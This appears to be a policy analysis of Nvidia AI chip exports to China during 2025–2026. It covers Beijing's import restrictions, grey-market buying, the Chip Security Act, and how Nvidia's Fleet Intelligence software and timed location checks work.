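About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Another source said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

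The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion in sales had included all of them, Nvidia would have received only $4,000 per chip. Either that figure excluded most of the stockpile, perhaps because Nvidia had not yet sold the chips or had recorded the sales elsewhere, or the sources overestimated the stockpile's size.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne reports that she gave no reason. Beijing's restrictions are one possible cause, but Nvidia may also have become more cautious. 黃 reports that Nvidia's board had set up a committee to oversee export controls, and that its new chairman had spoken about the effect of national security on the company's markets. At the start of December 2026, the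 largest Chinese companies had some H200s, but far fewer than they were licensed to buy, and Nvidia was not shipping any more.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5% to 10% of these orders. Customers who expect a shortage often order more than they need, so actual demand is probably below three million. But even a tenth of that would be a large purchase from a company that the CAC had publicly accused of selling insecure chips fifteen months earlier.

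### The Micron review

China had used a formal procedure against an American chipmaker two years before the H20 affair. On 31 March 2023 the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of products that Micron, the memory-chip maker, sold in China. The rules allow 30 working days for an initial review, or 45 if officials extend it, and another 15 for ministries to comment. If the ministries disagree, a special review follows, which normally takes up to 90 working days.

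The Micron review took about seven weeks, well within the ordinary timetable. On 21 May the CAC announced that Micron's products had failed the review because they had "relatively serious" security problems that threatened the supply chain of China's critical information infrastructure. It published no technical details, so outsiders had as little basis for judging the finding as they later had for judging the allegation against the H20.

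The resulting ban on purchases applied only to operators of critical infrastructure, which under Chinese law are organisations in sectors such as telecommunications, energy, transport and finance whose failure could seriously harm the country. The ban did not apply to makers of phones, laptops or cars, or require anyone to remove chips they already had.

Micron first estimated that it would lose a low to high single-digit percentage of its revenue. It raised the estimate in June 2023, after government representatives and infrastructure operators contacted some of its customers, including phone makers, about their future use of its chips. Companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for about a quarter of Micron's revenue, and Micron now thought that half of that, or roughly an eighth of its total revenue, was at risk.

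It is hard to measure how much the ruling cost Micron. Its worldwide revenue fell by about half in the 2023 financial year, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, but mostly because of a slump in memory prices that had begun before the review. The clearest evidence is an October 2025 Reuters report that Micron would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered from the ruling. The company planned to keep selling to Chinese car and phone makers, and to Chinese customers with data centres abroad.

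China did not review the H20 as it had Micron's products, or publicly order anyone to stop buying it, yet the chip's sales in China almost disappeared within months. Informal guidance can reach further than a ruling because it has no stated limits. A phone maker could read the Micron decision and see that it was exempt, but a company that received a notice about the H20 had to guess what officials would tolerate. Guidance also suited a government that might want some Nvidia chips later, because officials can reverse course more easily when they have no published finding to withdraw.

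The comparison is limited because Micron's Chinese customers could switch to memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix without losing much performance, and Nvidia faced American licensing problems that Micron did not. The two cases also show that a Chinese security finding need not have much to do with remote control. A memory chip has no network connection of its own and is poorly suited to a kill switch, but the CAC still found Micron's products unsafe for infrastructure.

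### What buyers chose when the state did not decide for them

Official sales reveal what Beijing permitted. To learn what Chinese buyers wanted, it is more useful to look at purchases that avoided official approval.

Demand on the grey market was strong throughout. The Financial Times estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its rules on the H20. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. AsiaOne reported that by the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

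Scarcity explains much of the price increase, so it doesn't directly measure trust. But it does show that some buyers would pay far more than the official price for a chip whose firmware Nvidia controls. If Washington ever used a kill switch, smuggled chips would be an obvious first target, because their owners have no licence or contract with Nvidia. People who buy them seem either to think this is very unlikely or to value the chips enough to take the risk.

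One buyer was Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which conducts research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on its export blacklist in 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan, according to procurement records found by Reuters and described in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). That is about $67,000 per chip, two and a half times what Nvidia had reportedly planned to charge.

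The university had also rented Nvidia chips through five contracts that year. Its cybersecurity school signed two of them in January. Each cost about 441,000 yuan and covered seven months' use of servers containing eight H200s. The school wanted the servers for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training an existing AI model further. Another of the university's institutes paid for at least 24 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to simulate structures and fluids.

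Nvidia did not deliver its first licensed H200s until August, so the servers rented in January either held chips that had reached China another way or were outside the country. The records contain little about where the hardware came from. But a computer security department at a military-linked institution chose Nvidia chips months after the government had discouraged their use for national security work. The 2025 notices concerned the H20, and the school may have considered its project harmless or kept sensitive data off the servers, but it evidently didn't consider American chips too dangerous to use.

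Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that other universities and research institutes, several with close links to the defence industry, were buying or renting restricted Nvidia chips. According to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026), when a journalist asked about Northwestern Polytechnical's purchase, a foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the details and criticised American blacklists, but did not criticise the university for buying American chips.

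Some of the official buyers also look doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes a New York Times investigation into two companies with permission to buy H200s. It found that both had listed empty offices as their addresses, and that their executives had links to firms under American sanctions for supplying the Chinese military. If the chips were meant for military suppliers, the organisations with the most to lose from an American kill switch were still working to obtain hardware that might contain one.

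Large companies also rented computing power abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest AI models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres. This avoids both the American ban on exports to China and Beijing's limits on imports. In return for better hardware, the companies accepted at least as much American control over the chips, and arguably more, since the operator of the data centre must also obey American export rules.

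All this evidence comes from organisations that bought the chips. Companies that avoided Nvidia for fear of remote control would not show up in procurement records or grey-market prices, and there could be many of them. The evidence shows only that a substantial group of informed Chinese buyers, some of them in sensitive fields, wanted the chips despite the allegation.

### Four explanations for Beijing's restrictions

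Because so many buyers wanted the chips, the restrictions have to be explained by the state's motives. Commentators have suggested four: fear of remote control, support for Chinese chipmakers, bargaining with Washington, and offence at remarks by American officials. All four could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

In August 2025, Beijing restricted American chips most tightly in government and security work, where a shutdown or leak would do the most harm, as a government that feared remote control would. But it let in some H200s after discouraging the H20, even though the two chips share an architecture and Nvidia signs the firmware for both. A government with that fear should treat the H200 at least as strictly, and there is no public sign that Beijing first inspected it or obtained new assurances from Nvidia. It would be very odd for officials to allow imports of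 such a similar chip if they had found a backdoor in the H20.

Support for domestic chipmakers explains that difference. Huawei and other Chinese companies could offer substitutes for the weakened H20, so each H20 sold in China potentially took a sale from them. Chinese chips could not yet match the H200, especially in training. A government protecting its industry would therefore block the H20 and ration the H200.

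According to AsiaOne's summary of a July 2026 report in The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, which means running finished models, the companies were to give priority to Chinese processors. An industrial policy of steering buyers towards Chinese chips for any work those chips could handle would produce this rule. Fear of remote control could produce it too, because a shutdown during inference cuts off services that people are using, whereas one during training delays a new model.

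If Beijing was using the restrictions as leverage, it should have tightened them before negotiations and relaxed them after winning concessions. Some of the timing fits. The summons came just after trade talks in Sweden, and Chinese regulators announced their competition finding against Nvidia in September 2025, while the two governments were meeting in Madrid. Refusing the H20 could also have been a way to hold out for a better chip, which Washington eventually offered.

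Beijing's next moves fit the bargaining explanation less well. Reuters reported the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres within a week of the meeting between Trump and Xi. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, China kept most of the chips out throughout 2026. A negotiator who wins a concession doesn't normally refuse to use it. Beijing may have wanted something else more, such as access to advanced memory or chipmaking equipment, but if bargaining can explain both tighter and looser Chinese restrictions, it predicts very little.

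Offence at remarks Lutnick made in an interview on 15 July 2025 may have led Chinese regulators to discourage H20 purchases. He said that the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or even third-best chips, and that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported in August that some Chinese leaders had found the remarks insulting and that regulators had responded by discouraging purchases.

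Anger at Lutnick's remarks may well have helped start the campaign, since the security ministry's warning, the summons and the notices all came within about a month of them. But anger should fade or ease with better treatment, yet the restrictions lasted more than a year and continued after Washington decided to sell a much stronger chip. Besides insulting China, Lutnick had described a strategy of making it dependent, which a government could have good reason to resist even if it were described politely.

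Support for domestic chips explains most of the pattern, especially the contrast between the H20 and the H200. Fear of remote control probably mattered for government systems, where officials had for years wanted to replace foreign technology. Bargaining and offence help explain the timing in the summer of 2025, but little after that. Nobody outside the Chinese government has seen the discussions behind these decisions, so the weight given to each motive here is a judgement based on behaviour. The security argument would have been useful to officials whichever motive came first.

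### A simple model of the choice

A small calculation helps to explain how a company and its government could look at the same chip and disagree. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose a buyer can choose between a vendor-controllable chip and an alternative that no outsider controls but that performs less well. Each has a net value, which is what the chip earns over its life minus the cost of buying and running it. Let *q* be the chance that someone uses the control against the buyer, and *L* the loss if that happens. The buyer should take the controllable chip if

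net value of controllable chip − *q* × *L* > net value of alternative.

Suppose the controllable chip has a net value of $18,000 and the alternative $10,000, and that losing the use of the controllable chip would cost $40,000, including interrupted work and a replacement. If *q*, the probability of that loss, is 5%, the expected loss is $2,000, so the controllable chip is still worth $16,000 and the buyer chooses it. At 25%, the expected loss is $10,000, so the chip is worth only $8,000 and the buyer prefers the alternative. The two are worth the same when *q* is 8,000 ÷ 40,000, or 20%. A company could therefore think there was a 10% chance of an American shutdown and still sensibly buy the controllable chip.

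The same reasoning can apply to the other purchases. If a grey-market seller charges $5,000 more, the advantage of the controllable chip shrinks to $3,000 and the buyer should refuse once *q* passes 7.5%. Someone who pays the higher price must either think a shutdown is less likely than that or have an unusually valuable use for the chip. A company that rents has less to lose because it doesn't own the hardware. If a shutdown would cost it only $10,000 in interrupted work, it could tolerate a *q* of up to 80%.

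For a state, the main difference is that a shutdown would probably affect every chip at once. In a country with a million controllable chips and a *q* of 5%, about 50,000 would fail if each chip faced that risk separately, and their owners could move the work to other machines. But if the risk came from a political decision to use a kill switch, the country would face a 5% chance of losing all million together, probably during a crisis and with no spare capacity to rent.

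The average number of lost chips is the same in both cases, but the damage is greater when every company's chips stop together. If only one company is affected, its customers can go to a competitor. A failure across all companies may cut off services that banks, hospitals, factories and government offices depend on. Suppose this raises the loss to $200,000 per chip. The state should then refuse once *q* passes 4%, a fifth of the company's threshold. At a *q* of 5%, every company would want to buy and the state would want to stop them, even if they agreed on the facts.

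A state may also see a benefit in buying the Chinese chip that a company would ignore. If each Chinese chip sold helps domestic manufacturers improve and the state values this at $3,000, the Chinese chip is worth $13,000 to it and the threshold falls to 2.5%. If it values the benefit at $8,000 or more, it should refuse the American chip even when *q* is zero. Beijing's restrictions are therefore weak evidence of what it believed about the H20.

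Companies that comply with the restrictions reveal just as little about whether they believe in the backdoor. If ignoring official guidance would cost a company more than $8,000 per chip, for example through lost government contracts, it should buy the alternative either way.

The model treats *q* as fixed, but for a state it may depend on how many chips the country imports. Disabling a few thousand chips would gain Washington little and damage Nvidia's reputation everywhere. In a serious conflict, Washington might accept that damage to disable most of a rival's computing power. Each additional import could therefore make a shutdown both more tempting and more harmful, so a government that fears remote control has a reason to set a quota rather than a ban. The limited H200 approvals of 2026 are consistent with this, but also with a plan to protect Chinese chipmakers.

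## The Chip Security Act and the dispute over its effect on buyers

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to ensure that exported AI chips come with some way of checking whether smugglers have taken them to a forbidden country. The CAC pointed to this kind of proposal when it summoned Nvidia, but the bill covers exports to every foreign country, not only China, so a data centre in Germany or Malaysia would also have to accept a check.

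Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate as S.1705 on 8 May 2025. The House version, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, followed a week later with the same main duty and deadline. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists four Republican and four Democratic House sponsors, led by Bill Huizenga of Michigan and Bill Foster, the former physicist whose remarks the CAC had probably drawn on.

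### The smuggling cases behind the bill

The sponsors' main concern was smuggling. A House committee on China had reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used advanced Nvidia chips, and ANI's *US panel advances chip security act to curb smuggling of AI semiconductors* (2026) describes the bill as a response to that report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case made the bill more urgent.

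Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

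These cases are good evidence that diversion happens, but not that location checks would stop much of it. A check can reveal that a chip is missing but cannot recover it, and a smuggler who has already been paid may not care. Checks might do more to deter companies, if one caught diverting chips would lose its licences and its supply of new chips.

### What the bill requires

The original bill covers chips under the export classification 3A090, which the government defines by performance, and computers under the related heading 4A090. It also covers products under other headings that reach the same performance. A House draft dated 15 July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), let Commerce narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which he offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026, makes a data-centre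 limit compulsory.

The H20 may have fallen outside the original bill because Nvidia designed it to stay below the thresholds. The June 2026 amendment might close this gap by adding products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the list.

The committee approved a substantially rewritten bill on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the committee's text and compares its deadlines with those in the original bill. Rehman is a blogger without legal training who wants faster enforcement, but readers can judge the quoted passages for themselves.

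| | As introduced, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days |
| What the check must establish | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
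| Methods listed | None | On-site audits, company attestations, timed signals and others that Commerce accepts | Same as March |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | A new rule must require a report when a check cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The rule may require such a report |
| Further mechanisms | Study within one year; Commerce must then require any it finds appropriate within two years | Study within two years; Commerce may then require them within two years | Same as March |

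Rehman assumes industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga did say the bill had benefited from industry feedback and technical help from the administration. The change came early, since the July 2025 draft already gave Commerce a year to impose the main requirement. Under the amendment's timetable, if the bill became law in late December 2026, Commerce would report to Congress in July 2027, propose regulations in September and impose the requirement by December. Further mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

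The change in what a check must establish matters more to buyers than the deadlines. Under the original bill, a chip licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur would be in the wrong place if its owner moved it to Jakarta. The later versions cover illegal diversion to a destination of concern, which the June amendment defines as a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country Commerce adds. A check would then only have to show that the chip was outside those countries, which requires much less information about the buyer.

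### How the permitted methods would affect different buyers

Commerce would decide which method to require. An on-site audit brings an inspector into the data centre without adding anything to the chip. The bill describes these audits as periodic, and Rehman points out that a company expecting an inspection could move incriminating equipment beforehand. Unannounced visits would solve that problem, but a buyer with confidential work in the building would find them harder to accept.

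A company attestation is a business's statement that all its chips are accounted for, not the signed report that a chip produces about itself. It is the least intrusive method, but not every buyer could use it. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have to be satisfied that an American company or its subsidiary kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia could meet that test, but a Malaysian company that owned and ran its own chips probably could not. It would then have to let auditors in or accept location checks by timed signal.

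A mandate could therefore lead some foreign companies to rent chips from American cloud providers instead of buying their own. Nvidia would still sell the chips, but to the cloud providers, and the foreign companies would depend on an American cloud provider as well as an American chipmaker.

Chinese buyers would have the fewest choices. ByteDance could not rely on an American company's attestation for chips it controlled itself, and auditors could visit its data centres in China only if Beijing allowed it. Unless Commerce accepted another method, only timed signals would remain, and they come closest to what the CAC complained about. The amendment tells Commerce to clarify how the rules would work in countries with data localisation laws, which restrict moving data abroad. China has such laws, so a Chinese buyer might get a different arrangement, but the amendment does not describe one.

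The reporting rules also changed in a way that affects honest buyers. The original bill requires an exporter to report evidence of a problem, such as credible information that a chip has a different user from the one on its licence. The committee's version requires it to report even a failure to confirm that nothing is wrong, once it has had reasonable time to investigate or repair the check. A data centre with an unreliable network connection could therefore be reported to BIS without anyone suspecting it of smuggling. The June amendment lets Commerce drop this duty.

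Both the original bill and the June amendment allow Commerce to keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. The amendment is gentler in most respects, but it extends the duty to supply information for this record from licence holders to anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security of an exported chip. Both versions tell Commerce to prioritise confidentiality when it adds further mechanisms, but neither applies that instruction to the record itself. A buyer who accepted only an annual audit could still appear in an American government database. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI.

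### Whether any version allows remote disabling

The original bill would have let Commerce impose a kill switch without returning to Congress, though no version of the bill requires one. It directed the department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase that could cover a slowdown or a complete shutdown. If Commerce found such a method appropriate, it would have had two years to require it on all covered chips before export.

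The study concerned smuggled chips, but any switch that resulted from it would have gone into every buyer's chips, because nobody knows at the time of sale which ones smugglers will take. The original bill also allowed Commerce to add mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. Foreign buyers had good reason to worry that this could lead to other controls, although the bill only required Commerce to study them.

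The June 2026 amendment removes that study and the broad reference to foreign policy objectives. It keeps a clause from the July 2025 draft intended to reassure buyers. Under the clause, nothing in the bill may be construed to direct the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. Its two examples are a kill switch and geofencing, which stops or restricts a chip outside a permitted area.

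This clause means that the bill does not order Commerce to require a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund, which quotes the clause, overstates its effect by saying that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because a prohibition would state that Commerce may not require one. The amendment also leaves the department's powers under other export laws intact, and it does not stop Nvidia from adding a switch voluntarily.

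Another weakness in the wording is that the later versions say Commerce "may" require further mechanisms, which permits it to do so but does not direct it to. A government lawyer could argue that a clause about what the bill directs Commerce to do has no effect on what the bill permits. A court might reject that argument and read the clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches at all. But a buyer planning to use a chip for five years would be safer with a plain ban on them, and the sponsors would give up nothing by adding one if they mean what their supporters say.

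The protection for cybersecurity also became slightly weaker. The July 2025 draft covered any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the June 2026 amendment covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it.

### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that the Commerce Department and White House officials work with industry to explore using new and existing location features on AI chips to make sure the chips are not in countries of concern.

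The sponsors present the bill as carrying out this recommendation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said it would advance the plan by implementing location verification. The two have the same purpose, and the later versions of the bill are closer to the plan than the original was, since both involve checking whether a chip has reached a particular group of countries. But the plan only recommends exploring location verification, while the bill would legally require it by a deadline. The plan also does not mention switching chips off.

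The administration supported the plan, but in July 2026 it had still taken no public position on the bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item republished by the office of Senator Jim Banks.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its sponsors were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

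In July 2026, senators put the Chip Security Act into a package of amendments to their version of the NDAA, together with two other bills on exports to China. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its own NDAA, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

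On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including the three bills in the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add the measures and that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. Congress was expected to release the final text within days.

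The bill therefore seemed likely to be in the final NDAA, but until the text appeared, nobody outside the negotiations could be sure whether it would be included or in which version. Faisal describes a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring, which sounds more like the later versions than the original. A late removal was also possible. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to have another chip export bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's NDAA.

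Together with the other bills in its package, the Chip Security Act would subject Chinese buyers to location checks and tighter limits on what they could buy or rent, with no better access in return. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and would also target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

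### Whether a mandate would drive buyers away

Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip industry's main American trade group, have both argued that foreign customers will choose a rival's product if American chips come with compulsory tracking. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, also urged Congress to leave chip measures out of the defence bill for the sake of the American AI chip industry.

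Location checks could plausibly push buyers toward foreign chips, because the bill would apply to Nvidia's American competitors too. A customer who objected to the checks could not avoid them by buying from AMD and would have to choose a foreign chip, most likely a Chinese one. Each such sale would help the foreign maker improve. But neither Nvidia nor the SIA appears to have documented a lost order, or published a customer survey or sales estimate, that isolates the effect of location checks.

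The H20 is the closest thing to a test of whether fear of tracking deters buyers, but it is a poor one, because official pressure on Chinese companies hides any effect that this fear had on sales. The episode suggests that a hostile government can use even an unpassed American bill against an American company. We cannot infer from it whether a bank in Frankfurt or a cloud company in Johor would refuse a chip because of a requirement to verify that the chip was not in China.

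Security is a better reason for such customers to object, since even those who trust Washington completely would have to worry about hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could introduce weaknesses into systems that run on American chips, including allied countries' systems.

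That criticism was strong against the original bill. Commerce would have had to require location checks within 180 days, while the study of new vulnerabilities was not due for a year and covered only further mechanisms, not the location checks. The June amendment improves this sequence by requiring consultation with security experts and a report to Congress before the checks become compulsory. The risk also depends on how location is checked, since an audit adds no software for a hacker to attack.

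Supporters reply that checks would increase sales, because Washington refuses or delays exports when it fears that the chips will end up in China. If it could see where the chips were, it could approve more sales to places such as Malaysia. Companies that sell tracking technology are among those who make this argument. They may be right, but like Nvidia they have a commercial interest in the outcome, since a mandate would create a market for their products.

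Their best evidence is the text of the original bill, which describes location checks as a way to allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to international partners. Commerce would also have to recommend ways to make export controls more flexible for chips with approved mechanisms. The July 2025 draft also raised the possibility of faster licensing for products with enhanced mechanisms. None of these provisions requires Commerce to approve any additional sales, so a Malaysian company would have to accept the check without knowing whether a licence would follow.

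The H200 is a modest precedent for the bill's supporters, since Washington attached security conditions when it began to consider sales of the chip to China. But there is no sign that better tracking led Washington to consider those sales. Some supporters oppose more sales to China regardless. Mast said it would be "nonsensical" to give China any advantage in AI chips.

Both arguments could be right about different countries. Suppose 100 companies in a country want to import chips, and Washington would approve 60 of them without location checks and 90 with them. If a tenth of the approved companies then refuse the check, the exporter sells to 81 customers instead of 60. It ends up with fewer customers only if more than a third refuse. In a close ally where Washington already approves all 100, the check adds no customers and loses any that refuse it.

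This is a reason to match the requirement to the risk. The June amendment would let Commerce vary the mechanisms by region and company. A trusted buyer in Britain might only need to file an inventory, while a new company in a smuggling hub might face timed signals. But a buyer singled out for stricter checks would learn how little Washington trusted it, and its government might object.

The amendment also partly addresses the industry's objection. Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign chips had become. It could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies and its other export powers had failed to deal with the competition, but it would first have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. The present debate lacks that kind of evidence, but the analysis would arrive only after the checks had begun, and customers who had already switched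 might not come back.

### Foster's account of Nvidia's private view

In March 2026 the SIA, of which Nvidia is a member, also attacked the bill on technical grounds, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises a November interview with MIT Technology Review in which Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this."

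Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. He is also one of the bill's sponsors, so his recollection alone should not settle the matter. But his account is plausible, because by then the bill allowed audits and company attestations, which need no new technology, and Nvidia had announced software in December 2025 that could indicate which country a customer's chips were in.

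The SIA and Nvidia's engineers might both have been sincere. The SIA represents many companies, some with far less software than Nvidia, and a check that works in a cooperative data centre may fail against a smuggler. But if Foster's account is accurate, the largest company affected by the bill did not share its trade group's main technical doubt. The bill's effect on customers would then be the more serious objection, and Foster's account does not address it.

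Foster also said that he planned to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, and to prove that they had one before they could connect. This would be a form of Petrie's renewable licence, which a regulator could withhold. The bill is only a plan by one member of Congress, but for buyers who suspect that location checks are a first step towards remote control, a sponsor's plan to take the next step is better evidence than anything in the Chip Security Act itself.

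Nvidia announced its own monitoring requirement for foreign neoclouds on 30 November 2026, while the defence bill was still under negotiation and before any law required one.

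## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: location checks as a condition of supply

In May 2025 Nvidia told Reuters that it could not track its chips after selling them. Seven months later it announced software that could indicate which country a chip was in, if the chip's owner chose to install it. Nvidia presented this software, now called Fleet Intelligence, mainly as a maintenance tool. An operator with thousands of chips could see on one screen which were overheating, producing errors or running the wrong software.

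Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" and assured customers that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. That assurance was probably meant for the Chinese government rather than for engineers who wanted to monitor airflow.

Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026, free of charge. By early November, cloud companies in South-East Asia had to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. On 30 November, less than a year after introducing the service as optional, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States.

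Nvidia was under heavy pressure by then. American authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, over the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due before Congress the day after the announcement. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, describes the new measures as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

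Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small number for this market. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Senator Chris Van Hollen cited a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed alone had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips.

### What the software collects and who sees it

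The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent gathers data and sends it to a service in Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view it.

According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent records each chip's serial number and the server's name, network addresses, driver and firmware versions, and disk details. It also regularly measures clock speed, temperature, memory use and errors. Nvidia says the agent gathers only data about the machines and their state, which would exclude customers' files and AI models. The company has published the agent's source code, which customers can read to check what the agent sends, but not what Nvidia does with the data afterwards.

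Even data about machines can be commercially sensitive. Readings from every chip would show how busy a neocloud was, and Nvidia sells chips to neoclouds and also runs its own cloud service. A neocloud negotiating its next order might not want Nvidia to know that a third of its chips were idle. There is no sign that Nvidia has used the data to gain a commercial advantage over neoclouds.

The US government can see some of the data too. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. The company has not made clear whether customers would give BIS a report or BIS would get the records from Nvidia. Customers who supplied the report themselves would at least know what officials had seen. But Nvidia would hold the data in either case, and American authorities could presumably demand it.

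Fleet Intelligence cannot disable anything, because its agent only reads data and cannot change a chip's settings. Customers can also uninstall it. Nvidia's power to sign new firmware is separate and applies even to customers who never install the tool.

Nvidia's documentation is less informative about location. The machine details it lists include a public internet address, which gives a rough idea of where a server is, but not the location itself. The dashboard can group machines by site, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* shows that customers create these groups and assign machines to them. An honest operator can use these labels, but they give a regulator little proof of where a machine is. When Nvidia announced the software, Reuters reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

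### How a timed location check works

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to reply limits how far away it can be. Suppose a neocloud has permission to run chips in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and there is a checking server in Singapore. A secure check would go as follows:

1. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, and starts a timer.
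2. The chip signs the number with its private identity key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server halves the time, because the signal travelled both ways, and multiplies the result by 200 km per millisecond.

If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 3 milliseconds travelling in each direction, so the chip is within 600 km of the server. Southern China is roughly 2,500 km from Singapore, and a round trip over that distance by fibre takes at least 25 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 6 milliseconds is therefore not in China.

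The result is an upper bound because nothing in an ordinary network can make the chip seem closer than it is. The chip may be much closer than 600 km. Cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment delays signals, and the chip takes time to sign its reply, all of which make it seem farther away.

A slow reply is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. If the chip in Johor is on a congested network and takes 30 milliseconds to reply, the delay shows only that it is within 3,000 km of the server, an area that includes both Johor and Hong Kong. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since one fast reply is enough to clear the chip of suspicion. If every reply is slow, someone has to investigate another way.

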